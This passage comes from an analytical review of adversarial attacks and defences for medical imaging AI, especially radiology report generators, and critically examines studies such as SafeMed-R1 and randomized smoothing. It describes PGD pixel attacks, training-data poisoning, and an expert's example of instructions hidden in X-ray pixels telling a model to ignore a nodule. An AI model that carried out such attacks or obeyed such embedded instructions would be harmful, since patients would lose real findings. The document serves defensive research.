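The newest cleaners use diffusion models, which add some noise to the scan and then remove it step by step, ideally removing the attack too. *MedFedPure* (2025) cleans only the scans that a detector has flagged, which limits the damage to unattacked scans. It is designed for hospitals that train a shared model without exchanging patients' images. On brain MRI scans, it raised accuracy under attack from 49.5% to 87.3%. A strong white-box attack normally brings an undefended classifier's accuracy close to zero, so 49.5% suggests that this attack was fairly mild. An adaptive attacker can also avoid the cleaning by getting a scan past the detector.

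## Defences tested on report generators and other medical text models

To show that a defence works on a report generator, a researcher would have to train the generator on altered scans, attack it again, and check whether its reports still gain or lose findings. A limited search found no study that did this, but it could easily have missed one, since it consisted of four queries to a preprint archive, one to PubMed and one to a general web search engine. The closest tests it found were on models that answer questions about scans, classify them, or write captions for everyday photographs.

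### Looking for a direct test

*Stress-Testing of Multimodal Models in Medical Image-Based Report Generation* (Carvalhido, Lopes Cardoso and Cerqueira, 2025) outlines a doctoral project to find weaknesses in report generators through targeted tests. Its ten references cover three report generators, but no attack on a medical model and no defence. The tests were due to end in March 2026 and the thesis in March 2027, so the project may still produce the missing experiment.

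In October 2025, Carvalhido, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues wrote in *XAI in Medical Image Report Generation* that researchers had applied only a few adversarial methods to report generation, and that the usual test datasets seldom contain perturbed images. The standard scores therefore don't measure how well a system withstands attacks. They credit Dong and colleagues with exploring defences for report generation, but this seems too generous, because the defence experiments in that survey cover classifiers, a segmentation model and a medical CLIP model. The CLIP model is the closest to a report generator because it learned from X-rays paired with reports, but it was tested on recognising diseases and didn't write any text.

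Irshad and colleagues made two CT report generators omit and invent findings. They argue that it is hard to reduce the risk without first describing the threat precisely, and they mention no defence in their abstract.

### Adversarial in name only

Some methods for training report generators have "adversarial" in their names but don't involve an attack. In adversarial reinforcement learning, a second network, the discriminator D, scores each generated report, usually by estimating how likely it is that a radiologist wrote it. The generator learns to write reports that score higher:

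maximise over θ: average of D(Y), where the generator writes Y from the unaltered scan x

Ordinary backpropagation doesn't work through a choice of words, so the method uses the score D(Y) as a reward and makes high-scoring reports more likely. Some developers also use clinicians' feedback, so that the reward depends on factual accuracy as well as natural prose.

This formula has no perturbation δ, so the generator isn't trained on altered scans or to keep its report stable when the pixels change. A discriminator that receives only the text could do harm, because it would give a top score to a fluent normal report on a patient with a pneumothorax. If the discriminator also receives the scan, it can penalise such a report, which may make the generator more accurate but not necessarily harder to attack.

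Other researchers alter the reports instead of the scans. *CT-based AI system for quantitative and integrated management of acute respiratory distress* describes a method called "text adversarial perturbation learning". The language model DeepSeek-70B edits a CT report by changing one or two details of a lung lesion, such as its texture or location. The developers then use the altered reports to train a model that matches scans with text, to make it more sensitive to small but clinically important differences. Two radiologists reviewed 500 of the altered reports and found over 95% of them clinically coherent.

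The altered reports resemble the false ones that MedFocusLeak's attackers use as targets, where "left" becomes "right". But the model is trained to reject a wrong report for a genuine scan, while a pixel attack alters the scan. Suppose the model scores the true report's similarity to the scan at 0.70 and the altered report's at 0.60. Training might widen that gap from 0.10 to 0.20, but if it also made the image features twice as sensitive to small pixel changes, an attacker would not need a larger perturbation than before. Researchers would have to attack the trained model to find out whether it had become more resistant.

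### Min-max training with a loss over words

The min-max formula for adversarial training extends to text if the developer replaces the classifier's loss with the sum over the report's tokens:

min over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of − Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x + δ) ]

In each round of adversarial training, projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the pixel change that makes the radiologist's report least likely. The developer then updates the model's weights to make that report more likely on the altered scan. Developers can train any report generator with usable gradients this way, but the model may learn the wrong kind of resistance.

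A model might give every correct token in a 60-token report a probability of 0.90. One pixel change lowers the probability of 30 tokens of harmless phrasing to 0.70, which raises the loss by about 7.5. Another lowers only the probability of the "no" in "no pneumothorax", from 0.90 to 0.05, which raises the loss by about 2.9. If both changes fit the budget, a perfect inner attacker chooses the first, so the developer trains the generator to keep its phrasing stable and does little to protect the "no".

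A developer could give each token a weight wₜ and use

− Σₜ wₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x + δ)

If the "no" has a weight of 10 and everything else has a weight of 1, the second change raises the loss by about 29, and the attacker prefers it. Somebody would then have to decide which words matter in every training report. An automatic labeller could do much of this, but its mistakes would give some words the wrong weight in the defence.

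The formula also assumes that the earlier words are correct, but they may be wrong when the model is in use. If an attack changes "small" to "large" early in a sentence, the model has to recover from an error that may never have appeared in training. The developer could let the model write its own report during the attack, but this would take longer and the result would be harder to score.

Adversarial training is also difficult when the attack really hides a finding. If a change within the attack budget erases a faint nodule, the generator is still trained to write "small nodule in the left upper lobe". It can do this only by using other clues or by mentioning nodules more often, including in patients who don't have one. In a classifier, this problem lowers accuracy on clean images. A report generator could describe a nonexistent nodule, complete with a size and a location, or it might rely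 less on the scan and fall back on stock sentences.

### An image captioner trained on FGSM examples

Rashid and Rivas (2024), in *AI Safety in Practice*, tried adversarial training on a general image captioner. Like a report generator, it has an image encoder (a Vision Transformer) and a text decoder (GPT-2, a small language model). They used everyday photographs from Flickr8k and COCO, and made adversarial images with FGSM at an ε of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 26 grey levels, far more than most medical attacks use.

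They then compared five versions of training. These are the BLEU scores on the test sets:

| Training | Flickr8k | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.232 | 0.281 |
| Adversarial images only | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Original and adversarial images | 0.215 | 0.289 |
| Both kinds, encoder frozen | 0.181 | 0.250 |
| Both kinds, decoder frozen | 0.050 | 0.092 |

Rashid and Rivas conclude that adversarial training makes the captioner more robust, and that training only the decoder gives nearly the same benefit with less computing power. But they don't make clear whether they tested the mixed-training models on clean images, attacked images or both. If the 0.289 on COCO comes from clean photos, it shows only that the training did no harm. The table also omits the ordinary captioner's score on attacked photos, which would be the most useful comparison. The second row comes from a captioner trained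 on adversarial images, so it doesn't measure the damage from attacking a normal one.

Even if the captioner was tested on attacked photos, FGSM is a weak attack. The training also seems to have used adversarial images generated once, in advance, while proper min-max training generates new attacks against the current weights at every update. A new PGD attack on the finished captioner could give a much lower score.

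Freezing the encoder, though it would be attractive for large report generators, leaves a serious vulnerability. If an attacker matches a scan's features to those of another patient's scan, the frozen encoder still produces the same misleading features after training, and an accurate decoder will describe the other patient. Training the decoder cannot fix this without making it worse at describing genuine scans.

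The very low scores with a frozen decoder don't prove that robustness depends mainly on the decoder. Rashid and Rivas suggest that a fixed GPT-2 can't adjust to the encoder's changing features. If they froze it before it had learned to caption, the low scores would mostly reflect the model's failure to learn the task.

### SafeMed-R1 and questions about scans

The most substantial test on medical images is *SafeMed-R1* (December 2025), by Pramana, Ray, Jaya and Wijaya. They used nearly 89,000 image-question pairs, covering eight types of scan, from OmniMedVQA, a collection of mostly multiple-choice questions about medical images. They kept 17,662 pairs for testing. The model was Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with four billion parameters. One version answers directly, and another writes out its reasoning first.

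Training has two stages. The first is min-max training on the token loss, with PGD as the inner attack. The second combines adversarial training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning:

1. Alter the image to lower the reward that the model's answers are expected to get.
2. Have the model write several answers about the altered image.
3. Score the reasoning in each answer with a separate reward model.
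4. Subtract the group's average score from each answer's score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
5. Update the weights to make the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

For example, four answers that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get adjusted scores of about −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. Because the model learns from altered inputs, this is adversarial training in the security sense, unlike the discriminator methods. The direct-answer version goes through only the first stage.

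The table shows accuracy averaged over the eight types of scan:

| Model | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no medical fine-tuning | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, direct answer | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with reasoning | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| SafeMed-R1, direct answer | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| SafeMed-R1, with reasoning | 91.5% | 84.5% |

This is a big improvement, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than three percentage points. The direct-answer version lost no accuracy on clean X-rays (92.8%, against 92.2% with ordinary fine-tuning). The adversarial pipeline took 192 hours per type of scan on 16 large graphics cards, a third longer than the standard one.

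The headline gain of 59 points compares SafeMed-R1 with a model that ordinary fine-tuning seems to have made much more vulnerable to attack. Compared with the same model before any medical training, the gain under attack is 25 points. That comparison is also uncertain, because the scores for the models without fine-tuning are whole numbers for every type of scan, which suggests a small sample of questions, perhaps 100 per type.

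The attack may also have been fairly weak. If most questions have four options, 25% is about what guessing would give. A strong attack with access to the weights should push accuracy well below that, as PGD did with medical classifiers. The attack raises the loss on the whole response, which may weaken it because much of the perturbation could go toward changing the wording of the reasoning instead of the answer.

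In training, PGD took five steps of 0.002 with ε at 0.01, just enough to reach the edge of the budget if it starts from the original input. The paper doesn't seem to give separate settings for the test, and if the test used the same five steps, SafeMed-R1 was tested on the same attack used to train it. According to the method description, PGD changes the image, but according to the appendix, it changes the "input embeddings", the lists of numbers that the model computes from its input. If the appendix is right, the ε of 0.01 doesn't correspond to any number of grey levels, and the training attack may not match anything a person could do by editing an image file.

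The developers acknowledge that they tested only PGD on the visual input and didn't try Carlini-Wagner, attacks on the text or adaptive attacks on the reasoning. Their accuracy of 84.5% is therefore best read as an upper limit on accuracy under stronger attacks.

The SafeMed-R1 paper also concludes that explicit reasoning improves robustness, because the reasoning version did 2.2 points better under attack than the direct one. But without adversarial training, the reasoning version did about a point worse. The two SafeMed-R1 versions also had different amounts of training, so the extra training stage could explain the difference. The appendix names the reward model as ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a general-purpose judge that reads only text, so it can reward reasoning that sounds coherent but can't check that reasoning against the scan.

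These results show that min-max training can work on a vision-language model that produces text. But a report contains many decisions to protect, rather than the single answer to a question about one scan. If a report contained 14 independent decisions, each right 84.5% of the time, all 14 would be right in only about 9% of reports. Real findings aren't independent, so the true figure would differ, but most reports could still contain an error even if accuracy on single questions looks good.

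### Repairing a model that learned from altered data

In *Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied the case where an attacker has altered some of a model's training data, but a hospital wants to use the model anyway.

The researchers pre-trained CLIP models on ROCOv2, a collection of captioned radiology images, after altering up to 30% of the image-caption pairs. For some models, they used PGD to move an image's features towards those of an unrelated image. For others, they used a language model to change up to five words of the caption so that it named a different body part or reversed a finding.

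Their defence, RAN (rectify adversarial noise), leaves the pre-trained model alone. It passes the model's features through a small two-layer network, which it trains to lower

L = L_CE + α · (L_MSE + L_COV) + β · L_ADV

L_CE is the usual classification loss. L_MSE keeps the new features close to the old ones, and L_COV discourages different features from carrying the same information. L_ADV is meant to push the classes further apart. The coefficients α and β are 0.01 and 0.015. The hospital needs only the model's features, so it can use the method even when the supplier keeps the model's weights private.

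RAN was tested on classifying chest X-rays into 14 categories and on answering questions. The second task was also classification, because the model chose each answer from a fixed list. The table gives scores on ChestX-ray14 and SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, for the same small network trained with and without the extra loss terms.

| Pre-training data | X-rays, without RAN | X-rays, with RAN | Questions, without RAN | Questions, with RAN |
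|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.2 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 83.8 |
| 20% altered images | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 83.0 |

RAN raised the X-ray score by 1.6 points when a fifth of the images had been altered, but also by 1.3 points when none had. On the questions, the gains were 1.2 and 1.0. Most of the benefit seems to come from generally better fine-tuning, and only 0.2 or 0.3 points could come from repairing adversarial damage. There was little damage to repair, because altering a fifth of the images lowered performance by only one point. In another comparison, models pre-trained with random noise in the caption input scored slightly lower than those pre-trained on adversarial captions at every level tested.

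With 5% of the images altered, the AUC without any fine-tuning rose slightly, from 65.2 to 65.5 on ChestX-ray14 and from 68.6 to 69.5 on CheXpert. Han, Jin and colleagues suggest that a little noise helps the model generalise, but the gains are small enough that ordinary variation between training runs could explain them.

The test scans in these experiments are unaltered, so RAN is a defence against bad training data, and its results don't show whether a model would resist an attack on a patient's scan. The team also showed that an altered image could make LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model, write a wrong description. But when they applied RAN to LLaVA-Med, they measured its answers to ordinary questions. The score rose from 84.2 to 85.1 on one dataset and fell from 85.3 to 85.2 on another. Using RAN on a report generator would also require a new version of L_ADV, because a report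 doesn't belong to a single class whose centre the training could move.

*Aloe-Vision* (2026) deals with misleading information rather than poisoned data. It released medical vision-language models in standard and robustness-trained versions, and tested them with ambiguous inputs and misleading cues, including cues that encourage a model to agree with the user. The robustness-trained versions consistently did better on these tests and about equally well on normal ones. Their robustness training used FracAtlas, a set of X-rays for detecting fractures, but the benefit carried over to other specialties and types of image. This training could help a report generator that receives a misleading clinical note along with the scan. The tests don't appear to include optimised pixel changes, and a model that ignores a false hint in the text may still be highly vulnerable to PGD.

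### What randomized smoothing guarantees

With adversarial training, a developer can say only that the attacks somebody tried have failed. Randomized smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. *SafeMed-R1* includes it as a second layer of defence. The method has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the scan and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel.
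2. Run the model on each copy and count the answers.
3. Return the most common answer.

An attacker who shifts the scan slightly also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the shares of the vote can't change much. If the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the answer can't change under any perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

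Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ at 0.25 and these two probabilities, R is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32.

This is a small radius for a scan. Changing every pixel of a 224 by 224 image by 2/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.76, more than five times the radius. If an attacker spreads the change evenly across the image, the certificate covers only about a third of a grey level per pixel. If the attacker changes only one pixel, it could shift by up to 81 grey levels without changing the answer.

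Raising σ increases the radius but also adds noise that obscures the scan. At a σ of 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels out of 255. Reaching a radius of 1.76 with the same probabilities would require a σ of about 1.37, which is more than the whole range from black to white. A more consistent model would also increase the radius, but to reach 1.76 at a σ of 0.25, it would have to give a different answer on fewer than about one noisy copy in a trillion.

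Sampling could not verify that, because the software has to estimate p_A from a limited number of copies and use a cautious lower bound. If 1,000 copies all give the same answer, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.993, which certifies a radius of 0.62. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is only about 0.95.

*SafeMed-R1* gives the formula and procedure but reports no certified radii. Its developers say that certification still requires a lot of computation for large vision-language models. The 84.5% accuracy was measured against PGD and is not certified. MedRDF, the majority-vote defence that Ashraf and colleagues describe, also uses noisy copies and produces a "robust metric" to indicate confidence in a diagnosis. It was designed for classifiers, and its metric is not a proven radius.

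A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a model that called every scan normal would always get a unanimous vote, even when it was wrong.

### Why a report has no single class to certify

Smoothing works only if enough noisy copies of the input produce the same answer. For a multiple-choice question, software can extract the chosen option from each response and count the votes, as *SafeMed-R1* proposes. The certificate then covers only that option, so the reasoning before it could still change completely.

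Two noisy copies of a scan will rarely produce identical reports. If each of 60 words had a 95% chance of matching the most common version, and the matches were independent, only about 5% of the reports would match it completely. The procedure needs more than 50% of the reports to match, so it would certify nothing. Most of the disagreement would also be harmless differences in wording, such as "no effusion" and "no pleural fluid", which would count as votes for different reports.

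A more sensible approach would be to certify each finding separately. An automatic labeller would read every noisy report and record whether it states each finding on a fixed list. With only two possible answers, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

In this made-up example, σ is 0.25 and the figures ignore sampling error:

| Finding | Noisy reports that state it | Result of the vote | Certified radius |
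|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 97% | Present | 0.47 |
| Pneumothorax | 10% | Absent | 0.32 |
| Lung nodule | 40% | Absent | 0.06 |

The certificate for all three findings together has a radius of 0.06, the smallest of the three. Smoothing could also harm a patient without any attack. If the nodule is real and the generator reports it from the original scan, smoothing can still lose it, because the noise makes it disappear from most of the copies. The vote then removes it from the report, and the certificate guarantees that small pixel changes won't restore it.

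Such a certificate would need a list of findings that includes side, size and severity. If the labeller records only "pneumothorax", an attack could change the report to place the pneumothorax in the right lung instead of the left without breaking the guarantee. Labelling mistakes would also weaken the certificate, because it applies to the labels and not to what a doctor would understand from the text. The software would also have to account for the number of findings it certifies, because with 14 findings at 99.9% confidence each, the combined confidence could be as low as 98.6%.

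The hospital would then need a report that matches the votes, because the certificate wouldn't apply to the generator's normal report on the original scan. A program could write fixed sentences from the certified findings, or a language model could turn them into prose without seeing the scan, though someone would have to check that it didn't add or drop anything. Processing the noisy copies would also take a lot of computing time. At five seconds per report, 1,000 copies of one scan would take about 83 minutes, unless the hospital ran many of them in parallel.

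## What reviews and incident records show about report generation

Reviews of adversarial attacks in medical imaging already collect and sort the studies, so they are a second check on how rarely researchers have tested report generators. The most detailed counts include no studies of generated text, partly because they stop in 2024.

### Study counts by task

For *A Survey on Adversarial Deep Learning Robustness in Medical Image Analysis* (2021), Apostolidis and Papakostas searched a literature database for "adversarial attack" and "medical" and counted 103 papers, the earliest from 2018. Most dealt with classification, a smaller group with segmentation, and only three with reconstruction, the step that turns raw scanner data into an image.

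*Security and Privacy in Machine Learning for Health Systems* (de Aguiar, Traina and Traina, 2023) covers 40 papers selected from 1,330 records published between 2018 and 2022: 17 on attacks, 14 on defences and nine on privacy. *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (Dietrich, Gong and Patlas, 2025) does discuss report generation, alongside the older tasks. Its abstract gives neither search dates nor the number of studies.

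The table compares these reviews with the survey by Dong and colleagues. The figures for that survey are approximate counts of the rows in its two summary tables, and a study that covers two tasks counts under both. A dash marks a missing count.

| Review | Period | Studies | Classification | Segmentation | Reconstruction | Text generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apostolidis and Papakostas | 2018 to mid-2021 | 103 | Most | Second most | 3 | – |
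| de Aguiar and colleagues, attacks | 2018 to 2022 | 17 | At least 11 | At least 3 | – | – |
| Dong and colleagues, attacks | 2018 to September 2024 | 58 | 46 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Dong and colleagues, defences | 2018 to September 2024 | 70 | 50 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Dietrich and colleagues | Published November 2025 | – | Discussed | Discussed | Discussed | Discussed |

Adding up the rows would count many papers more than once. The categories also differ. For example, Dong and colleagues list one attack on ultrasound under classification but describe it in their text as an attack on the reconstruction settings.

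None of the survey's 58 studies targeted generated text, so report generation was probably a very small part of the field in those years. If one in 20 attack studies had targeted generated text, a random sample of 58 would have missed them all only about 5% of the time, though the survey isn't a random sample.

It is much less informative about the field today. The attack table has 20 studies from 2021 and only two from 2024, so it barely covers the period when developers began building report generators around large language models. The attacks on medical text models described earlier, such as Medusa and MedFocusLeak, date from 2025 and 2026. Dietrich and colleagues may include report generation only because they wrote later, and they still wrote too early to include the attack on CT report generators that Irshad and colleagues presented in July 2026.

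Reviews can also miss studies because of how they search. De Aguiar and colleagues excluded preprints, where new attacks often appear first. They also required "medical image" or "medical imaging" as a search term, so they could have missed a paper that only used "radiology report generation". By their percentages, about 15 of the 1,330 records came from the engineering database IEEE Xplore and about 570 from ScienceDirect. The IEEE Xplore share is strangely low for a field with so many engineering papers, which suggests that the search worked better in some databases than in others.

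Other reviews are harder to compare. *A Comprehensive Review and Analysis of Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Adversarial Attack* groups its studies under classification, segmentation and detection. Tel Aviv University's subject terms for *Adversarial attacks in radiology*, a systematic review by Sorin, Soffer and colleagues, include chest X-ray classification but nothing on written reports. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* covers only eye images, so its search would have missed studies of radiology reports.

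*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (January 2026) includes language models and draws on 41 core studies from 2019 to 2025. It groups the studies by type of model, not by medical task. The selection also favoured studies that reported reproducible poisoning attacks with measured results. This is reasonable for showing what is possible, but the 41 studies can't be used to estimate how often poisoning fails.

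### Why fewer people attack report generators

Convenience probably explains much of why early studies attacked classifiers more often than report generators. To get a classifier to attack, a researcher can take a network trained on everyday photographs and fine-tune it on labelled scans. Apostolidis and Papakostas found that most studies used pre-trained networks, with ResNets popular for classification and U-Net, a standard medical network, for segmentation. Training a report generator requires scans paired with full reports, which far fewer datasets contain.

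This explanation has become weaker with time, because someone who wants to attack a report generator can now find one. R2Gen dates from 2020, and researchers comparing CT report generators in 2026 had four published systems to choose from.

Computing requirements are also less of an obstacle than they seem, at least for attacks on X-ray models. As a rough estimate, one PGD step through a decoder with seven billion parameters takes about 20 trillion operations if the model processes 700 tokens of image and text. That's around a thousand times as many as a step on a ResNet-50, but a modern graphics card could do them in about 0.2 seconds. Forty steps on each of 1,000 X-rays would take a little over two hours. An attacker who only tries to match the encoder's features can skip the decoder.

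Adversarial training, as in SafeMed-R1, takes far more compute than an attack, which may explain the lack of defence tests. The lack of attacks is harder to explain this way.

The lack of an agreed definition of success seems more important. Suppose an attack on 100 reports changes the wording of 60. An automatic labeller finds a different set of diseases in 25 of them, 12 lose a real finding, and four lose one that would have changed the patient's treatment. The attack's success rate could defensibly be reported as 60%, 25%, 12% or 4%. Irshad and colleagues first had to choose their own definition.

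Scores based on shared words make this worse. *Measuring What VLMs Don’t Say* (Parikh, Feragen and colleagues, 2026) describes decoding strategies (rules for choosing each next word) that get high scores while producing repetitive, safe text that leaves out clinical terms. A researcher who chose the decoding strategy by its word-overlap score could therefore get a generator that only looks robust.

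Carvalhido and colleagues face a similar problem in their plan to stress-test report generators, because AI researchers have no agreed definition of stress testing or standard procedure for it. They propose using methods that explain a model's output to find the image features that most affect the report, then altering those features step by step. One tool they discuss, RadEdit, uses masks to control which parts of a medical image change and which stay fixed.

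That would produce more useful tests than random noise, but it may miss the worst case, because PGD can combine thousands of tiny changes that no explanation method would mark as important. In the outline of the doctoral project, Carvalhido and colleagues also say that choosing test methods was difficult early on, because a model can have so many kinds of limitation. They planned to gather and discuss results from January to September 2026.

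Expert grading is slow but feasible. If two radiologists each spent three minutes comparing each of 500 pairs of reports, they would need 50 hours in total. Testing three generators against three attacks would take 450 hours, which is a lot to ask when radiologists are in short supply. Classifier studies usually avoid this work because their images already have labels. Grading a smaller sample and using it to check an automatic score would take much less time.

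### Whether classifier results carry over

The gap may matter less than these counts suggest. Most report generators have an image encoder, often from the same family of networks as the classifiers that researchers have repeatedly attacked. If a pixel change corrupts the encoder's features, a decoder of any size has to write the report from them.

I think this is a good reason to expect report generators to be vulnerable, but it doesn't show how vulnerable they are or which errors an attack would cause.

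A classifier and a decoder can also use the same features differently. A ResNet classifier normally averages its features over the whole image, while R2Gen's decoder receives them patch by patch.

An attack that changes a classifier's answer may not change the generated report. In a simplified example, an X-ray has 49 patches, and the classifier reports a pneumothorax if their average score is above zero. Five patches show the pneumothorax and score 6 each, and the other 44 score −0.6, so the average is about 0.07. An attack that lowers every patch's score by 0.1 brings the average below zero and changes the classifier's answer. The five pneumothorax patches still score 5.9, so a decoder that concentrates on them could still report the pneumothorax. PGD usually pushes a classifier much further than this, so its effect may often carry over to the report, though not necessarily.

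According to Dong and colleagues, attacks on medical models also transfer better when the attacker's model and the target have similar training data and architectures. How developers fine-tune a model may matter too. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested medical vision-language and segmentation models on altered images, and performance fell most with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Two generators built on the same encoder could therefore differ in robustness. However, the benchmark used perturbations specific to medical imaging, and optimised attacks might give a different ranking.

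Resistance to attack seems to carry over from an image encoder to the system built on it less reliably than weakness does. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) took image encoders that had already had adversarial training, aligned them with text, and attacked them with ten steps of PGD at 1/255. Medium-sized encoders trained only to classify everyday photographs kept limited robustness on the new tasks, while those with adversarial pre-training on large collections of images and text did better. A hospital therefore has reason to worry about a fragile encoder, but a robust classifier is weak evidence that a report generator built from it would be safe.

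Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, tested transfer more directly. They attacked MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, with full access to its weights, and then tried transfer attacks on other medical and commercial models. But they used only 18 cases, three for each of six image types, and none were chest X-rays. If an attack worked on nine of the 18, the true success rate could be anywhere from 26% to 74%. All the cases showed confirmed cancers, so they are better suited to testing whether an attack can hide a cancer than whether it can invent one.

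A direct test of carry-over would be fairly simple:

1. Train a small classifier for one finding, such as pneumothorax, on the features from a report generator's own encoder.
2. Run PGD against that classifier, without using the decoder.
3. Give the altered scans to the generator, and count how many reports lose a pneumothorax that they stated before.
4. Repeat the count with random noise of the same size, and with PGD run on the whole generator.

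Suppose random noise removes the finding from 5% of the reports and an attack on the whole generator removes it from 80%. If the classifier attack removes the finding from 70%, most of the effect carries over, and the many classifier studies are a good guide to attacks on report generators. A rate of only 15% would make them a poor guide. The experiment would need several findings and several generators, because the effect would probably carry over more to a system like CLarGen, which predicts findings before it writes, than to one that generates text directly from features.

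### Attacks outside the laboratory

Cyberattacks on hospitals are common, but the recorded ones are mostly ransomware and data theft. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) cites at least 289 incidents at healthcare providers in the EU in 2024. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, made up an estimated 71% of the incidents that disrupted patient care. In the United States, the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in healthcare in 2025.

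Cyberattacks can badly disrupt imaging without fooling any model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI specialists strive to minimize cybersecurity risks* reports that one researcher had no access to his data for over 16 weeks after the cyberattack on Ireland's health service, the HSE. Such cases are not evidence of adversarial attacks, because the attackers didn't need to alter a scan or know anything about a model.

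Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), told Healthcare in Europe that no published data exist on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments. He also said that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, but it's hard to see how anyone could know that without data. Nobody can pick out the adversarial attacks if there are no published figures on attacks against radiology departments. We would need a systematic search of incident databases and court records to say with any confidence that no adversarial attack has happened.

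*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* cites a market report which predicted that, through 2022, 30% of cyberattacks on AI systems would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. This forecast covers all three kinds of attack across every industry and doesn't record any cases in hospitals.

An adversarial attack would also be hard to notice. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, but somebody who removes a finding from a report wants to go unnoticed. Suppose a hospital generates 1,000 reports a week and 5% of them omit something important. The number of omissions would average 50 a week and typically vary by about seven either way, so one extra a week would not stand out. The hospital would have a better chance of detecting the attack if it kept the scanner's original file and compared it with the file the model received.

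### Motives and the access they need

Dong and colleagues consider financial gain the biggest incentive for adversarial attacks, because health insurance fraud is already widespread. Ridley, in *Is artificial intelligence vulnerable to cyberattacks?*, reports a similar view from Finlayson and colleagues' study, that bad actors have the opportunity and the incentive. Financial gain is a plausible motive, but the existence of fraud doesn't show that fraudsters would use adversarial attacks to commit it.

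A dishonest clinic already has its patients' scans, so it wouldn't need to break into anything. It could also write a false report by hand, which is much easier than running PGD. Altering the pixels makes sense only if an insurer runs its own model on the scans before it pays. The clinic probably wouldn't have that model's weights. It could try a query-based attack, but each query might be a separate claim, and submitting several hundred unusual claims would be risky. A transfer attack would be more practical, but the clinic couldn't easily check that it worked before submitting the claim.

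Patients also have a motive to tamper. Apostolidis and Papakostas mention people who might alter test reports to get compensation. A patient who brings in scans on a disc has had full control of the files and could alter them without hacking. The hospital could expose the change by repeating the scan, at least if a real finding would still be there.

*Potential cyber threats against AI models in radiology*, a note by the law firm Reed Smith, covers the Pittsburgh mammogram study and adds companies that want to change the results of a clinical trial to the list of possible attackers. Such a company might handle the images itself, but it would have to alter many of them. In a trial with 200 patients in each group, where half of each group respond to treatment, about 20 more treated patients would have to appear to respond before the difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.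 The company would also need to know which patients were in which group, which blinding is meant to prevent. A report generator would be an odd target, since trials usually depend more on measurements, such as tumour size, than on written reports.

Dong and colleagues also mention terrorism and unfair competition. An outside saboteur would need access to the image archive or the network, and most criminals with that access could make more money from ransomware. Secretly changing one scan is more useful to someone who wants to harm a particular patient or discredit a particular product. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*, Renato Cuocolo, a radiologist at the University of Salerno, suggested at the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026 that an attacker could also put realistic fake evidence into a hospital's archive and set off a legal dispute over fraud.

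Poisoning requires access to the training data rather than the patient's scan, so the likely attackers are insiders at a supplier or at a hospital that contributes data. They would have to act long before they benefited and couldn't be sure which hospitals would buy the model.

In 2020, *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* favoured pixel changes over forgery, partly because image generators were hard to train, needed large datasets and might not produce realistic results. Commercial image models have since removed much of that difficulty, so forgery may now be the easier way to get a false finding into a report.

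### What professional guidance and regulation ask for

The American College of Radiology and SIIM published cybersecurity guidelines in 2025 for radiology staff and the people who run their computer systems. Four of the people who wrote the guidelines discussed the threats and defences at SIIM's 2026 meeting. According to Healthcare in Europe, they recommended several layers of physical, technical and administrative safeguards, continuous monitoring and regular staff training. They also warned against loading discs or USB drives into a hospital's system without a careful check. Such a check would make it harder for a patient to bring in altered scans.

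Reza Forghani, a co-author of the article, described AI as an additional threat that can affect image reconstruction, add or remove artefacts and distract radiologists. The article's list of places where data is at risk includes the preparation of radiology reports. This concerns the security of data moving between systems, and a hospital could secure every transfer while still using a report generator that is vulnerable to pixel changes of a few grey levels. The security measures would still help, because an attacker needs access to a scan to change its pixels.

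In *Special Report Highlights LLM Cybersecurity Threats in Radiology* (2025), RSNA announced separate advice that calls for security measures to prevent the malicious use of large language models in healthcare.

Cuocolo specifically named models that turn images into reports as one of the targets, and warned that an attacker could hide written instructions in the pixels of an X-ray, such as an order to ignore a nodule. He wants clinical "red teams", in which radiologists try to make a model fail, and "sentinel" models that monitor other models for suspicious behaviour.

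Red teams that include radiologists would be valuable because radiologists know which errors would hurt patients. Cuocolo argues that if a radiologist can fool a system, a hacker can exploit it. But a radiologist who finds no failure in a hundred awkward scans hasn't shown that PGD would fail too, so a red team also needs somebody who can compute gradients. Sentinel models would face the same adaptive attacks as other detectors.

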